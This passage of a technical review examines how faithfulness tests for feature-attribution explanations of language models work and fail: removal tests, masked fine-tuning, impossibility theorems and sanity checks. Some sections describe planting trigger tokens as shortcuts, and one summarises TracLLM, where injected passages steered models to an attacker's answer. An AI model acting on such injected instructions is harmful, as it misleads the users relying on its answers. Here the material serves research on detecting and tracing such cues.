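|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 29.8 | not tested | 36.5 | not tested |
| Gradient | 3.1 | 25.4 | 18.7 | 50.7 |
| Gradient times input | 28.4 | 16.9 | −10.7 | 41.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.5 | 35.1 | −13.9 | 56.7 |

On entailment, integrated gradients was the best method for RoBERTa but worse than random for the LSTM. Madsen and colleagues recommend no method for general use and conclude that developers have to test the methods on their own task and model. They found that integrated gradients, which takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient, was rarely worth the extra computation.

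Recursive ROAR can make a method seem less faithful than it is, because the masking can leak the correct label. The methods explain that label, so the tester may mask "bad" in negative reviews but leave it in positive ones. The retrained model can then learn that "bad" is a sign of a positive review, and its performance may rise. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak never makes a method seem more faithful than it is.

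The test also requires many training runs, about 50 for one method on one dataset with ten steps and five random seeds. It no longer tests the model the developer started with, because every result after the first removal comes from a new model trained on different text. The test shows whether the chosen words carry information that this type of model can learn to use, so an auditor who has to explain one deployed model needs a different test.

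### Making missing words familiar

A fix that takes less compute is to train one model to handle missing words from the start. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of each text to the training data, with the same label but at least half of the words removed at random. Accuracy on whole texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the choice of removal operator made almost no difference to accuracy.

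This training also changed the scores of explanations. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the best word sets from a random search had a comprehensiveness of 55.8 points for the ordinary model and 31.6 for the model trained with missing words. Hase and colleagues take such differences as evidence that unfamiliar inputs can inflate the measure. That is plausible, but the training also teaches a model to find the right label from whatever words remain, so the second model may depend less on any particular set of words. If so, some of the difference is not an error in the measure.

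Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, use a similar method. During fine-tuning, they leave half of the examples in each batch whole and mask a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in the other half. They tested this with RoBERTa on 16 datasets and found no loss of performance on whole texts. When they masked every token, the models fine-tuned this way did about as well as always guessing the most common label, while ordinarily fine-tuned models did worse.

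A statistical check also compared the model's internal values for the masked test inputs with those for randomly masked validation texts. The inputs passed consistently after masked fine-tuning, except on a few datasets at 100% masking, but did not pass consistently after ordinary fine-tuning. A pass can't prove that an input is familiar to the model, but most removal tests have no such check.

On the measure used for Recursive ROAR, leave-one-out scored 171 for film-review sentences, signed integrated gradients 106 and the plain gradient 40. Scores can exceed 100 because a signed method can remove the words that support a label and leave those that oppose it. The model then predicts the opposite label and performs worse than it would with no information. Leave-one-out again has an advantage because it uses the same operation as the test.

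Masked fine-tuning took up to about twice as many passes through the training data as ordinary fine-tuning, far fewer than repeated retraining requires. It tests the deployed model if the developer deploys the version trained this way. It can't check a model already trained in the ordinary way, and it doesn't apply directly to most models that write text, because they have no mask token.

*F-Fidelity* (2024) instead fine-tunes a copy of the model being explained, so that it adapts to altered inputs before the test. To validate this measure, the researchers added increasing amounts of random noise to an explanation method, so they knew the correct ranking of the versions in advance. F-Fidelity recovered the ranking better than earlier measures on images, time series and text. This is good evidence that it detects random errors, but weaker evidence that it detects systematic ones, such as a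 method's tendency to favour the first word. F-Fidelity also tests explanations on the fine-tuned copy, which may not rely on the same words as the original model.

Removal tests that use masks can run on the released version of Steerling-8B, the August 2026 model from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, without a copy, because its original training included texts with anywhere from a few to almost all of their tokens masked. The loss in capability seems moderate, since the model's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. But random masks rarely hide exactly the most important words, so some test inputs could still be unusual for the model. The approach also doesn't help an auditor who can't choose the model.

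Soft masking needs no training and leaves the model unchanged. It zeroes each dimension of a word's vector with a probability that depends on the word's importance score. In a test of sufficiency, a word that scores 0.8 might keep about 80% of its dimensions, and a word that scores 0.1 about 10%. The test therefore uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. However, a vector with a fifth of its dimensions zeroed does not correspond to any word, so the inputs still differ from those the model was trained on. The result may also depend on the coordinates the model uses, because the method zeroes dimensions separately.

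### Random words as a control

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, March 2026) also tests explanations without changing the model. It keeps the top 20% of tokens and either deletes the rest or replaces them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, excluding tokens that are typical of one label. With each removal method, it compares the explanation with 50 random sets of the same number of words.

They measure how much of the prediction the kept words retain:

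$$\text{retention} = \frac{F(R \text{ kept}) - F(\text{empty input})}{F(x) - F(\text{empty input})}$$

This is a rescaled version of sufficiency, with 1 for a prediction that stays the same and 0 for one that falls to the level of an empty input. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive and an empty input 0.50. The attention scores select "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words gives 0.72, so the retention is

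$$\frac{0.72 - 0.50}{0.78 - 0.50} = 0.79$$

Replacing the other words gives "gorgeous a seductive an", with a probability of 0.61 and a retention of only 0.39. The same two words beat 46 of the 50 random sets under deletion (a win rate of 92%), but only 68% of them under substitution. The paper calls the second result "weakly faithful", although its own scale counts any win rate above 60% as faithful. The example shows how much the choice between deletion and substitution can change how strong an explanation appears.

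Basu and Chakraborty tested scores from gradients and from attention averaged over all heads and layers. They used seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-2, LFM2, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and DeepSeek. The four English tasks, with 500 examples each, were judging film-review sentences, judging full film reviews, entailment and sorting news by topic.

Switching operators moved attention's win rate across 55%, the paper's threshold for positive evidence, in 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The table lists those five, followed by one case in which the operators agreed.

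| Model and task | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, entailment | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1, full film reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| GPT-2, film-review sentences | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek, film-review sentences | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| LFM2, news topics | 57.0% | 51.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, entailment | 77.3% | 77.5% |

Three of the five changes are smaller than nine points, so those verdicts depend on where the threshold lies. The first change is much more serious. For Llama 3.2 on entailment, the gradient's win rate was 83.7% with deletion and 83.4% with substitution. A developer who used only deletion would conclude that attention and gradients were about equally good, but would reject attention if they used substitution instead.

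In 18 of the 56 deletion settings, the explanations had win rates below 50%, meaning they usually lost to random words. Fourteen of the 18 involved gradients. In several film reviews, the gradient ranked "a" highest and missed the adjectives. However, nine of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, and the paper's margins of error for other settings range from about 2 to 6 points, so some of these explanations may be no worse than random words.

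Some of the models may also have had no good reasons for the scores to identify. In a separate test of prompts, GPT-2 labelled only 52% of film-review sentences and 31% of entailment examples correctly with the standard prompt, about the same as guessing. The wording of the prompt also affected the win rate of GPT-2's attention scores on film-review sentences, which was 72.7% with the standard prompt and 43.4% with a shorter one.

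Using GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, Basu and Chakraborty then measured how much the top-ranked words overlapped with the words that people had marked as evidence for entailment. This overlap had no detectable correlation with the win rate, and all the coefficients were between −0.04 and 0.04. The samples were large enough to detect correlations of about 0.14 fairly reliably, so a weaker relationship remains possible. The result supports keeping human judgements out of tests of faithfulness.

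Substitution can also distort the text, so it isn't a neutral standard for judging deletion. "Gorgeous a seductive an" is no more natural than "gorgeous seductive", and a replacement word can add evidence of its own. On long film reviews, substitution usually gave higher win rates than deletion, perhaps because deleting 80% of a review does more damage than replacing it. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating any gap between them as a measure of uncertainty. This seems reasonable, though the results may also agree because both methods damage the text in similar ways.

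The test takes about 15 minutes for one model and dataset on a single graphics card, while F-Fidelity needs hours of fine-tuning for each configuration. Unlike F-Fidelity, it measures the behavior of the model as deployed, including any odd reactions to incomplete text.

### How to get a good score without a good explanation

A method can also score well by searching for whatever words the test rewards. Hase and colleagues built such a method, called Parallel Local Search. It starts from ten random sets of words, makes small changes to them and keeps those that improve the score. Each method could run the model about 1,000 times per explanation.

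For the ordinary model on yes-or-no questions, the search reached a comprehensiveness of 72.8 points, compared with 52.0 for LIME. Even a random search, which tries random sets and keeps the best one, reached 55.8. Random search also beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons across datasets and models.

Hase and colleagues recommend searching directly for the words that give the best comprehensiveness or sufficiency score when the model has been trained on inputs with missing words. They consider this legitimate because the two measures define what they want an explanation to do. The search makes sense if a user wants the set of words whose removal has the largest effect. But it runs separately for each measure, so it can return different sets for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. A high score on the measure used in the search is also no longer independent evidence of faithfulness.

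The danger is greatest when a model gives strange outputs for incomplete text. When Feng and colleagues cut the question about Tesla to "did", the model's confidence rose, so the sufficiency of "did" is 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13. Lower sufficiency is better and the full question would score 0, so a search for low sufficiency would favour "did", which is meaningless on its own. Hase and colleagues note that the measures are easier to optimise on unfamiliar inputs, because more sets of words push the model's confidence to 0 or 1.

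Researchers can also improve a result without changing the explanation, by choosing the test after seeing the scores. Simply keeping more words may improve the result. On German texts, the win rate of GPT-2's attention scores rose from 47.2% with the top 10% of tokens to 66.6% with the top 50%. To prevent this, researchers can fix the operator, the number of words and the threshold in advance, and check the final explanations with a test that was not used to produce them.

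### One model, three measures and three winners

Even without unfamiliar inputs or gaming, tests of faithfulness can reach opposite conclusions. Shanklin and colleagues proved this in November 2026 for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity treats the importance scores as forecasts. If $a$ is the list of scores and $I$ is a change that the tester subtracts from the input, then

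$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(a \cdot I - [F(x) - F(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

The product $a \cdot I$ is the predicted drop in the target, and the bracket contains the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better. If each change removes one word, infidelity compares each word's score with its leave-one-out effect.

The proof uses a model with four inputs, which could stand for four words. The target is 20 when all four are present. Removing them one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The target is 1 for the first two words alone, 7 for the second and third, 6 for the last two, and 5 for the first and last. Three explanations then give these results, with the top two words as the rationale:

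| Scores for the four words | Top two words | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | First and second | 0 | 20 − 1 = 19 | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Second and third | 25.5 | 20 − 7 = 13 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Third and fourth | 28 | 20 − 6 = 14 | 20 − 1 = 19 |

Each explanation does best on one measure. The first does as well as possible on infidelity because its scores exactly match the effects of the four single-word removals. But its top two words alone support very little of the target, so it comes last on sufficiency. It also comes last on comprehensiveness. Any two of the measures rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders.

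Adding a word never lowers the target of the model in the proof, so the model isn't erratic. Dividing all the numbers by 20 would turn the targets into valid probabilities without changing any ranking. The three measures conflict because the words interact, so the effect of removing one word doesn't determine the target that a pair of words produces alone. The example proves that such conflicts are possible, but it doesn't show how often they occur in real language models.

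### Justifying the choice of a test

Shanklin and colleagues argue that more precise measurement cannot resolve such conflicts, because the measures test different claims. Each test requires choosing which altered inputs to compare, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They propose that developers justify these choices by three things: the form of the explanation and what it is meant to explain, the rules that govern it, and its purpose.

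Their case study concerns the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants, which must state the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in predicted risk among factors such as credit history, and selects the factors with the largest shares as the reasons.

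Applicants need to learn from the notice where they fell short of approval, so Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference profile close to the approval threshold. The bank's procedure allows this, but its worked example uses a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor.

The purpose of an explanation does not determine how to treat factors that interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the two interacting factors 2 each, so a notice that lists the top two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give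 the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by their individual effects would solve this problem, but two factors that each trigger the same penalty would then both score zero, as redundant words do under leave-one-out. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't offer a replacement for the bank's ranking. They ask a lender that uses it to explain why shares of responsibility should decide which reasons an applicant sees, and how those reasons help the applicant find errors or improve a later application.

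## Testing scores on models whose cues are known

A removal test has no known correct answer to compare an explanation with, because nobody knows which words the model relied on. Researchers can create one by training a model to use a shortcut, then check whether an explanation method finds that shortcut.

### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, set out a procedure with six steps:

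1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single token that decides the label.
2. Copy some examples from a real dataset, insert the shortcut at random positions and change the labels to match it. Add these copies to the original data, which makes the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data, and check that they do about equally well on ordinary examples.
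4. Test both on new examples whose labels depend only on the shortcut. The first model should score close to 100% and the second about 50%.
5. Score the words in these examples with each explanation method.
6. Check how often the shortcut's tokens come out on top.

They tried this with an LSTM and BERT on film-review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments that were either toxic or harmless. The planted tokens appear nowhere in the original data, and they formed three kinds of cue:

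- **Single token:** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** the same two tokens decide the label, but only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** the text contains both "#0" and "#1", and whichever comes first gives the label.

For two-token cues, the researchers also put one special token into some ordinary examples without changing their labels, so one token alone did not reliably predict the label.

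Every model trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7% on the cue-only tests, and the ordinary models scored 50%. This is strong evidence that the mixed-data models used the cue, since nothing else in those texts indicated the label.

The main measure, precision, is the share of the cue's tokens that a method ranks at the top (in first place for the single token, and in the first two places for the other cues). Three datasets and three cues give nine results for each model. The table shows the range and the average:

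| Method | BERT: range | BERT: average | LSTM: range | LSTM: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.87–1.00 | 0.98 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.61 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.34–0.46 | 0.42 | 0.20–0.60 | 0.35 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.44 | 0.35–1.00 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.44 | 0.67–1.00 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, mask (BERT) or unknown-word (LSTM) baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.65 | 0.71–1.00 | 0.84 |
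| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.59–1.00 | 0.83 | 0.66–1.00 | 0.85 |

For BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient scored at least 0.99 in seven of the nine settings. The mean of the gradient scored less than half as high, probably because positive and negative entries cancel out. For the LSTM, the ranking largely reversed, and gradient times input scored higher than the L2 norm. On cues with two tokens, the LSTM's L2 norm scored between 0.50 and 0.56, about what it would score if it found one of the two tokens each time.

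The L2 norm may have done well on BERT partly because of how the test works. Changing a planted cue can flip the model's prediction, which favors a measure of sensitivity, and methods only have to locate the cue, not identify which label it supports. In the removal tests by Madsen and colleagues, the plain gradient did worse than integrated gradients for RoBERTa.

The choice of baseline for integrated gradients is disputed, and the results support Enguehard's preference for the mask token, at least for classifiers. With BERT, the mask token beat the zero vector in seven of nine settings and tied with it in the other two, and it beat the padding token in eight. Explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered the mask baseline's average from 0.65 to 0.46, as expected if the probability saturates along the path. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

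LIME was the only method that did fairly well on both models, but its precision depended on the number of altered copies. For BERT with the single-token cue in Wikipedia comments, precision rose from 0.67 with 100 copies to 0.98 with 1,000. Replacing words with the unknown-word token usually worked better than masking or deleting them. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because BERT's fine-tuning included unknown-word tokens but no masks.

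These numbers all come from one trained copy of each model and a single run, so small gaps between methods might disappear after retraining. The gap between 0.98 and 0.42 is more trustworthy because it appears across nine BERT models, one for each combination of dataset and cue.

### Weaker cues and models that write text

A cue that always decides the label is easy to detect. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted rarer and more natural cues. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews, which they had edited so that one actor's name went with praise and another's with criticism. When the names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, replacing a review's original actor with the misleading one lowered average accuracy from 77% to 44%. When they appeared in 1%, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name.

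Eshuijs and colleagues then tested whether each method's scores could distinguish the planted name from a random name in the same review. LIME did better than integrated gradients, and so did a new method based on attention heads. For each head with a large effect on the label, the new method multiplies the attention a token receives by the label information the head would copy from it. This takes one forward pass, compared with 3,000 for LIME. But they designed the method after studying how GPT-2 processes this cue, so the comparison favours it. They warn that it could give a final full stop a high score only because the model gathers information from the sentence there.

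If a model answers questions from documents, researchers can plant the cue in the prompt instead of training the model to rely on it. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) inserted passages that made models give an attacker's answer, then tried to trace the answer back to those passages. Their method scores groups of passages, discards the low-scoring groups and splits the others until single passages remain. It found 89% of the malicious passages from one attack, and did better overall than gradients and existing removal-based methods on six models, including Llama-3.1-8B.

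The answer key is less certain in this test because a planted passage may not be the only cause of the model's answer. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an injected instruction demands the answer "April 22, 2025", but an honest passage gives the same date, so the model might have given that answer without the injection.

A test can also use a cue that occurs naturally. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* explains why BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3 prefer one verb form over another, and measures how much of the positive score falls on the verb's subject. This needs no retraining, but it relies on the same assumption about grammar as Yin and Neubig's test.

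Some evidence from Gemma also suggests that the way gradients are pooled matters. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports that, in a replacement test on film-review sentences, changing the words with the largest gradient norms flipped 61–73% of labels, compared with 31–33% for gradient times input. The norms had no clear advantage on news topics. None of these studies repeats the full comparison of cues and methods on a large text-generating model, and given the reversal between BERT and the LSTM, BERT's ranking may not hold there.

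### Random labels, with nothing to find

The opposite test is to train a model on data that contains no cues. *Explanation Bias is a Product*, published in December 2025, did this with BERT and its more recent redesign, ModernBERT, using sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset mixed the words "table" and "the" with full stops, another contained only full stops and commas, and a third put a set of punctuation marks in random order. No position or token predicted the label, so the top-ranked token should have been equally likely to appear at any position.

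They trained each model with ten random seeds and applied six methods: LIME, Partition SHAP, plain gradients, integrated gradients, and versions of both gradients multiplied by the input. They measured how far the positions of the top-ranked tokens were from an even spread, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1. These are the results for four of the methods, with BERT first and ModernBERT second:

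| Method | Words and full stops | Full stops and commas | Mixed punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.39, 0.24 | 0.53, 0.66 | 0.44, 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.15, 0.07 | 0.11, 0.16 | 0.23, 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.15, 0.12 | 0.23, 0.07 | 0.24, 0.03 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.19, 0.22 | 0.26, 0.26 | 0.23, 0.10 |

The plain gradient had the strongest position bias of the six methods in five of the six columns of results. With ModernBERT, it heavily favoured the first token, while integrated gradients favoured full stops over commas. On average, ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on two datasets and the same amount on the third, but more bias towards particular tokens on all three.

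Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal these biases. On mixed punctuation, both were close to 0 for every method. The models had learned no useful rule, so removing the top token or keeping only that token hardly changed their predictions.

It is less clear whether the biases come from the methods or the models. The paper's title calls them a product of both, while its conclusion attributes them to the methods, on the grounds that nothing in the data favored any position. The title seems closer to the truth. A network trained on random labels still responds to its input, and it may respond more strongly to the first token than to the fifth. A gradient measures this sensitivity, so it may describe the model accurately even if the model is useless. The gradient's bias on mixed punctuation was also 0.44 for BERT but only 0.05 for ModernBERT, which a fault in the method alone can't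 explain.

The main evidence that the methods add bias of their own is that they disagree about the same network. This evidence is inconclusive, because methods that measure different things can disagree and all be correct. A more direct test would be to replace the token at each position and measure how much the output changes. Whatever the cause, a developer whose heat map highlights the first word or a full stop should check how often the same method does so on unrelated texts with that model.

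The researchers also trained classifiers to detect statements about causes in ordinary English. Each text had three sentences, and either all of them described a cause or none did. The researchers tested the sentences in every order. BERT's top-ranked word came from the last sentence slightly more often than chance would predict, especially in texts without causes. This could well come from the model itself, because a classifier may rely mostly on the last sentence when any of the three is enough to determine the label.

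### Scrambling the model's weights

An explanation that stays the same after everything the model has learned is replaced can't be describing what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two tests for image classifiers based on this idea. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. The second trains a new model on shuffled labels. The explanations should change in both cases.

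Plain gradients changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, gave almost the same heat maps after the weights were randomized. These heat maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the absolute values of the scores still ranked the pixels in a similar order, but the correlation fell to about zero when signs were included.

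Two 2021 studies of text seem to conflict. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the top quarter of tokens overlapped between two trained copies of a classifier, and between a trained copy and one with random weights in its final layers. It used four datasets and four models from the BERT family. Overlap is the Jaccard index, which averages about 14% for two random selections of that size.

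| Method | Two trained copies | Trained and partly random copies |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

Only KernelSHAP clearly distinguished a trained classifier from a partly random one. However, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) reports that integrated gradients for a BERT sentiment classifier changed almost completely, with a median similarity near zero.

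The sign may also explain this difference, because Zafar and colleagues used L2 norms while Kokhlikyan and colleagues added up signed scores. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also explain why text differs from images. Multiplying a gradient by the pixel values makes the image visible in the heat map, whatever the weights are. Word vectors have no such visible pattern, and their dimension scores partly cancel when summed. However, the averages Kokhlikyan and colleagues report cover only ten sentences.

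The overlap in the first study is also less damning than it looks, because the encoder, the large pretrained part of each model, kept its weights. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, write such a model as

$$f(x) = g(\phi(x))$$

where $\phi$ is the part that stays the same and $g$ the part that becomes random. If $\phi$ ignores a word, $f$ ignores it for every possible $g$, so a faithful explanation should give it a low score both before and after. Some similarity is therefore correct.

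A partly random classifier still responds to some words more than others, and a faithful explanation should find those words. Such explanations should therefore beat random word lists in a removal test, as they did, although Zafar and colleagues also found this result worrying.

Another measure is the share of tokens whose scores change sign when a model's weights are randomised. Pham and colleagues randomised the last layer of a BERT classifier and found that leave-one-out scores changed sign for 71% of tokens on film-review sentences and 56% on entailment. For scores that average over substitute words, the figures were 62% and 50%. Pham and colleagues count more changes as better, but if positive and negative scores are equally common, two unrelated lists would differ in sign about half the time. A figure of 50% therefore doesn't prove that a method ignores the weights.

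A method that assigned random numbers would also pass the test, because its explanation would change completely after every change to the model. Binder and colleagues prove that such uninformative scores do very well when explanations are compared using a standard measure of image similarity. In their experiments, guided backpropagation and relevance propagation did worse than gradients under randomisation but better in removal tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result also depends on the task. When each image contained two objects and only one decided the label, plain and guided backpropagation both passed.

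Weight randomisation is useful for rejecting methods but not for ranking them. Sarpong and Commey call it necessary but not sufficient. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) reports that removal-based methods reliably pass this test on images and tabular data, but passing doesn't show which of them describes the model best.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Unlike a researcher running a planted-cue test, a developer checking a new model usually doesn't know which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays and photos of dogs. They trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and trained normal models for comparison.

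The heat maps usually marked the tag when it was present and the model used it, but they also often marked it when the model did not use it. On the dog photos, the researchers compared gradient maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The similarity, where 1 means identical, was 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the normal model. For images without the tag, the heat maps gave little sign that anything was wrong with the model. No method reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

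They also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median rating for a model with a shortcut was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad heat maps, so the maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. Telling participants about possible shortcuts did not change the SmoothGrad rating. The rating fell to 2 only when participants knew what to suspect and the explanations came from a method that tests the model for named concepts.

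Text may be easier in one respect, because a heat map can single out a word more cleanly than a blur. But some textual shortcuts, such as the overlap between two sentences, don't belong to any particular word, and Bastings and colleagues deliberately left these out. A reader would notice "#0" at once, but an actor's name looks normal in a film review.

Rare cues are easy to miss. If a name appears in 0.3% of reviews, as in the GPT-2 experiment, someone who reads 100 randomly chosen heat maps has a 26% chance of seeing it at least once, even if the explanation method has perfect precision.

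*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may help detect unknown cues. But even if explanations of normal and shortcut models differ measurably, a developer often has no normal version of the model to compare with.

Heat maps are more useful once someone suspects that a model relies on a particular cue. Adebayo and colleagues recommend collecting inputs that contain the cue and making heat maps for the class linked to it. Since a normal model's heat map may also highlight the cue, the developer should then replace the cue with something neutral and see whether the prediction changes.

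## What the impossibility theorems prove

A mathematical proof can cover every model of a certain kind, not just those a researcher trained for a test with planted cues. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of scores, including integrated gradients and SHAP, cannot in general show how a model responds to changes near an input.

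One example is a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, which took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on survival. A developer makes the same inference by concluding that a classifier ignores a person's name because the name's score is near zero.

### A test no better than guessing

The theorem is about methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness, as before, means that the scores sum to the target's change from the baseline, which can be an average over several inputs. Linearity concerns models that add up a separate function of each feature:

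$$f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

For such a model, a linear method gives feature $j$ the score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model.

Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours, $g_0$ or $g_1$, a model shows when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its current value. For example, the target might rise with the feature under $g_0$ and fall under $g_1$. The user sees only the attribution and applies some rule to choose between them. The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of being right across all the models that follow $g_0$, and its sensitivity is the same for $g_1$. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for every rule,

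$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Guessing does equally well. Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, and always answering $g_0$ gives a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously within a window around its current value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside this window. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to include functions that follow $g_0$ or $g_1$ inside the window and are piecewise linear outside it. Large enough ReLU networks can represent such functions. The theorem does not apply to linear models, which cannot represent them.

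### Why the score misses the slope

With a single feature, completeness alone determines the score:

$$\text{score} = f(x) - \text{average of } f \text{ over the baseline}$$

This depends on the target's value at the input and at the baseline, but not on whether the target is rising or falling at the input. Take an input of 2, a baseline of 0 and a window from 1.5 to 2.5, and let straight lines connect these points:

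| Feature value | Target in model A | Target in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 (input) | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The feature scores 1 in both models, but a small increase in it raises the target in model A and lowers it in model B. If we change both targets at the baseline to −4, both scores become 5, even though nothing changes inside the window.

The general proof works the same way. It keeps the chosen behaviour inside the window and adjusts the slope of a linear piece outside it to give the score any chosen value. For inputs with many features, it uses a model that depends only on feature $j$, and linearity reduces the problem to one feature. This produces two models with different behaviours and identical attributions. Any rule based only on the attributions must choose $g_1$ with the same probability $p$ for both models, so its specificity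 is at most $1-p$ and its sensitivity is at most $p$.

Every complete and linear method gives the constructed feature the same score, so integrated gradients and SHAP would agree on models A and B, and neither could distinguish the two models. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that explanation methods must disagree. *The Attribution Impossibility* wrongly describes it as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Bilodeau and colleagues show that SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients under mild conditions.

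### Simple curves and trained networks

The constructed models could be too unusual for training to produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study the curves $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, where $n$ is at least 2 and $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that the score and the slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of the draws of $a$ if the baseline average of $x^n$ is between 1/2 and 1.

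For example, let $n = 2$ and let the baseline be −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The score is then $0.36a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens 31% of the time.

However, the printed proof also works only if the baseline averages zero, a condition missing from the theorem's statement. With a fixed baseline of 0.8, the sign would be wrong only about 2% of the time, because a baseline close to the input makes the score behave more like a slope.

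The researchers also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables (such as credit applications) and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and recorded whether raising it increased the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. They then tested how well each method's scores predicted these results. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

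These experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond contrived models, but they are weak evidence about words. The image features were single pixels, which probably affect an image classifier far less than "awful" affects a sentiment classifier. The version of LIME tested also added small random noise to the features, whereas the text version removes features.

Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can perfectly distinguish sensitive models from insensitive ones if the changes are small enough. Their statement implies one size of change works for all models, but their proof chooses the size separately for each model. The difference matters because a model can be flat at the input and rise steeply just beyond it. The contrast with complete and linear scores still holds for models that are straight lines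 inside the window, such as A and B, whose gradients are 1 and −1.

But removing a word is rarely a small change, so a gradient can still miss the effect, as it did for "awful" in the restaurant review.

### Vector dimensions and whole words

The theorem applies most directly to the dimensions of a word vector, because they are continuous. A positive integrated-gradients score for a dimension does not guarantee that raising it slightly would raise the target. Two qualifications apply even here. A zero baseline may lie inside the window if the dimension's value is already close to zero. The theorem also requires the model class to contain the constructed functions exactly. A transformer with softmax can only approximate their straight pieces, although a close approximation would probably cause the same problem.

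Whole words are different because a word is either present or absent, so there is no slope to find. Bilodeau and colleagues expect their proof to extend to discrete features with more than a few possible values, but a word's presence has only two. If a text has one word, completeness makes the word's score equal to the effect of deleting it. The same is true of every word in a model that adds a separate amount for each word.

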